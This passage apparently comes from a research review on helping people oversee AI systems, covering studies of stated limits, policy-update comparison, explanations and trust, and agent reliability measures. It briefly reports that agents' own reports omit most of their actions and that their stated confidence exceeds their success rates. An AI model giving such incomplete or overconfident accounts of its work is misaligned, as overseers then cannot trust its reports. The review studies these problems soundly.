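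People who saw the descriptions classified reviews and birds significantly more accurately than people who worked alone. But their overall accuracy was not significantly higher than that of people who saw only the AI's answers in any of the three tasks. The descriptions helped most clearly with two similar species of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these than people working alone, and the descriptions removed that disadvantage.

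People can read a stated limit and still not use it, as the results for the reviews show. Each review was either real or fake, so someone who knew that the AI was right only 20% of the time could have been right 80% of the time by always choosing the opposite answer. Yet the descriptions made no significant difference on the reviews they covered. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. An explicit instruction might have worked better than a percentage.

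The descriptions may also have affected how people handled items without them. Cabrera and colleagues report that people relied more on the AI for those items, which helped because it was right about 95% of them. The evidence is weak, since the two groups that had the AI did not differ significantly on these items. If the effect is real, it could be dangerous in novel situations, where undiscovered failures come with no warning. An overseer who is used to warnings may take the lack of one as a sign that the agent is reliable.

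### Showing where two versions differ

A stated limit that was correct can become wrong when developers update an agent. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested ways to help people judge whether an update is an improvement. In their experiment, an agent collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, participants watched it play and corrected its moves. A program then searched a set of ready-made policies and picked the one that best matched their corrections. The new policy could be better or worse than the old one, and the researchers told participants so.

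One group received only a notice that the agent had changed, and the update took effect automatically. The other three groups watched the old and new agents side by side and chose which to keep. Depending on the group, the agents played on the board the participants had just corrected, a random board, or the board where the two agents' scores differed most. The researchers counted a choice as correct if the chosen agent had the higher average score over 18 boards. The analysis included 280 people.

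Seeing the board with the greatest difference helped people most when an update had made the agent worse. They then chose correctly 72.7% of the time. People who saw only the familiar board chose correctly 42.0% of the time, so they accepted most of the harmful updates. The familiar board did help people judge performance on that same board. When an update had improved performance there, people who saw the familiar board were right 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for people who saw the board with the greatest difference.

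Despite this benefit, people were about equally satisfied with both displays, and they rated the familiar board higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent.

The statistical tests seem to have treated several choices by one person as independent, which overstates the certainty of the results, though a gap of 31 points is large. The method needs a simulator, a way to score the agents and a list of situations to try. It can also choose a misleading example. Suppose an updated agent scores 5 points more on one board and 1 point less on each of the other 17. The agent is worse on average, but the method would choose the one board where it improved, because the difference is greatest there.

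### The dispute over explanations and trust

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in their position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that explanations cannot make ordinary users' trust match how reliable a system is. One of their reasons is that explanations from language models lead people to rely more on wrong answers as well as right ones. They cite research in which people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as real ones.

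They also argue that a faithful explanation of a complex model is too complicated for most users, and that simplifying it enough for them to follow makes it unfaithful. They propose that experts test and certify systems instead, and point out that people safely take paracetamol although scientists do not fully understand how it works. Their criticism applies to explanations added to complex models afterwards, not to models simple enough to read directly.

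*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tests the first argument. High school graduates judged whether a language model had correctly answered difficult exam problems in mathematics and science. Each group had 25 people, and each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong. The share of wrong answers that people accepted can be calculated from the published precision and recall.

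| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| The model's reasoning text | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of that text | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

If an explanation only made people more trusting, it should have raised acceptance of right and wrong answers by similar amounts. The argument for the answer raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong ones by 5, so people seem to have got some information from it. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but the model's reasoning text led to the same share of correct judgements as those arguments did. People who saw arguments for and against accepted wrong answers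 least often, at a rate six points below that of people who saw no explanation. With about 100 wrong answers per group, that difference could easily be chance.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of agents programmed with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, found that people trusted a reliable system less when it came with full explanations than when it came with none. The researchers speculate that the explanations were too long or complex. In a study of people answering questions together with an AI, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%, while confidence only weakly predicted when people switched.

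The claim that explanations cannot calibrate trust is therefore too strong, but it is a fair warning about one-sided explanations that people cannot check against anything else. Xuan and colleagues found that participants became better at recognising what an explanation supports, but did not measure whether they trusted the model appropriately. Solomon and colleagues' participants became better at rejecting harmful updates by comparing the agents' behaviour, which is closer to the testing Afroogh and colleagues recommend than to an explanation of how a policy works.

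### Measured reliability instead of stated confidence

Overseers of language-model agents often rely on the agent's own report. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that such reports mentioned only about 9% of the actions the agents carried out. An agent's stated confidence is a poor substitute for the missing detail. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), agents' stated confidence consistently exceeded their success rate, though it still helped to rank tasks by how likely the agents were to succeed.

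Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve measures that testers can calculate by running an agent repeatedly. If it succeeds on a share p of its attempts at one task, its consistency on that task is:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds nine times out of ten scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that always fails scores 1 because its result is predictable. Other measures compare accuracy before and after a small change, such as rewording an instruction or renaming a tool's settings. These cover only the new conditions that the testers thought of. Across 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

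Developers could show users this kind of measured reliability instead of an agent's stated confidence, but nobody seems to have tested whether that helps. Cabrera and colleagues came close by telling people how accurate an AI was on each difficult type of item, but people made little use of this information on the hotel reviews. Ventura and colleagues displayed a reliability score based on how closely each picture resembled the AI's training data, but every group saw it, so the experiment could not show whether it helped.
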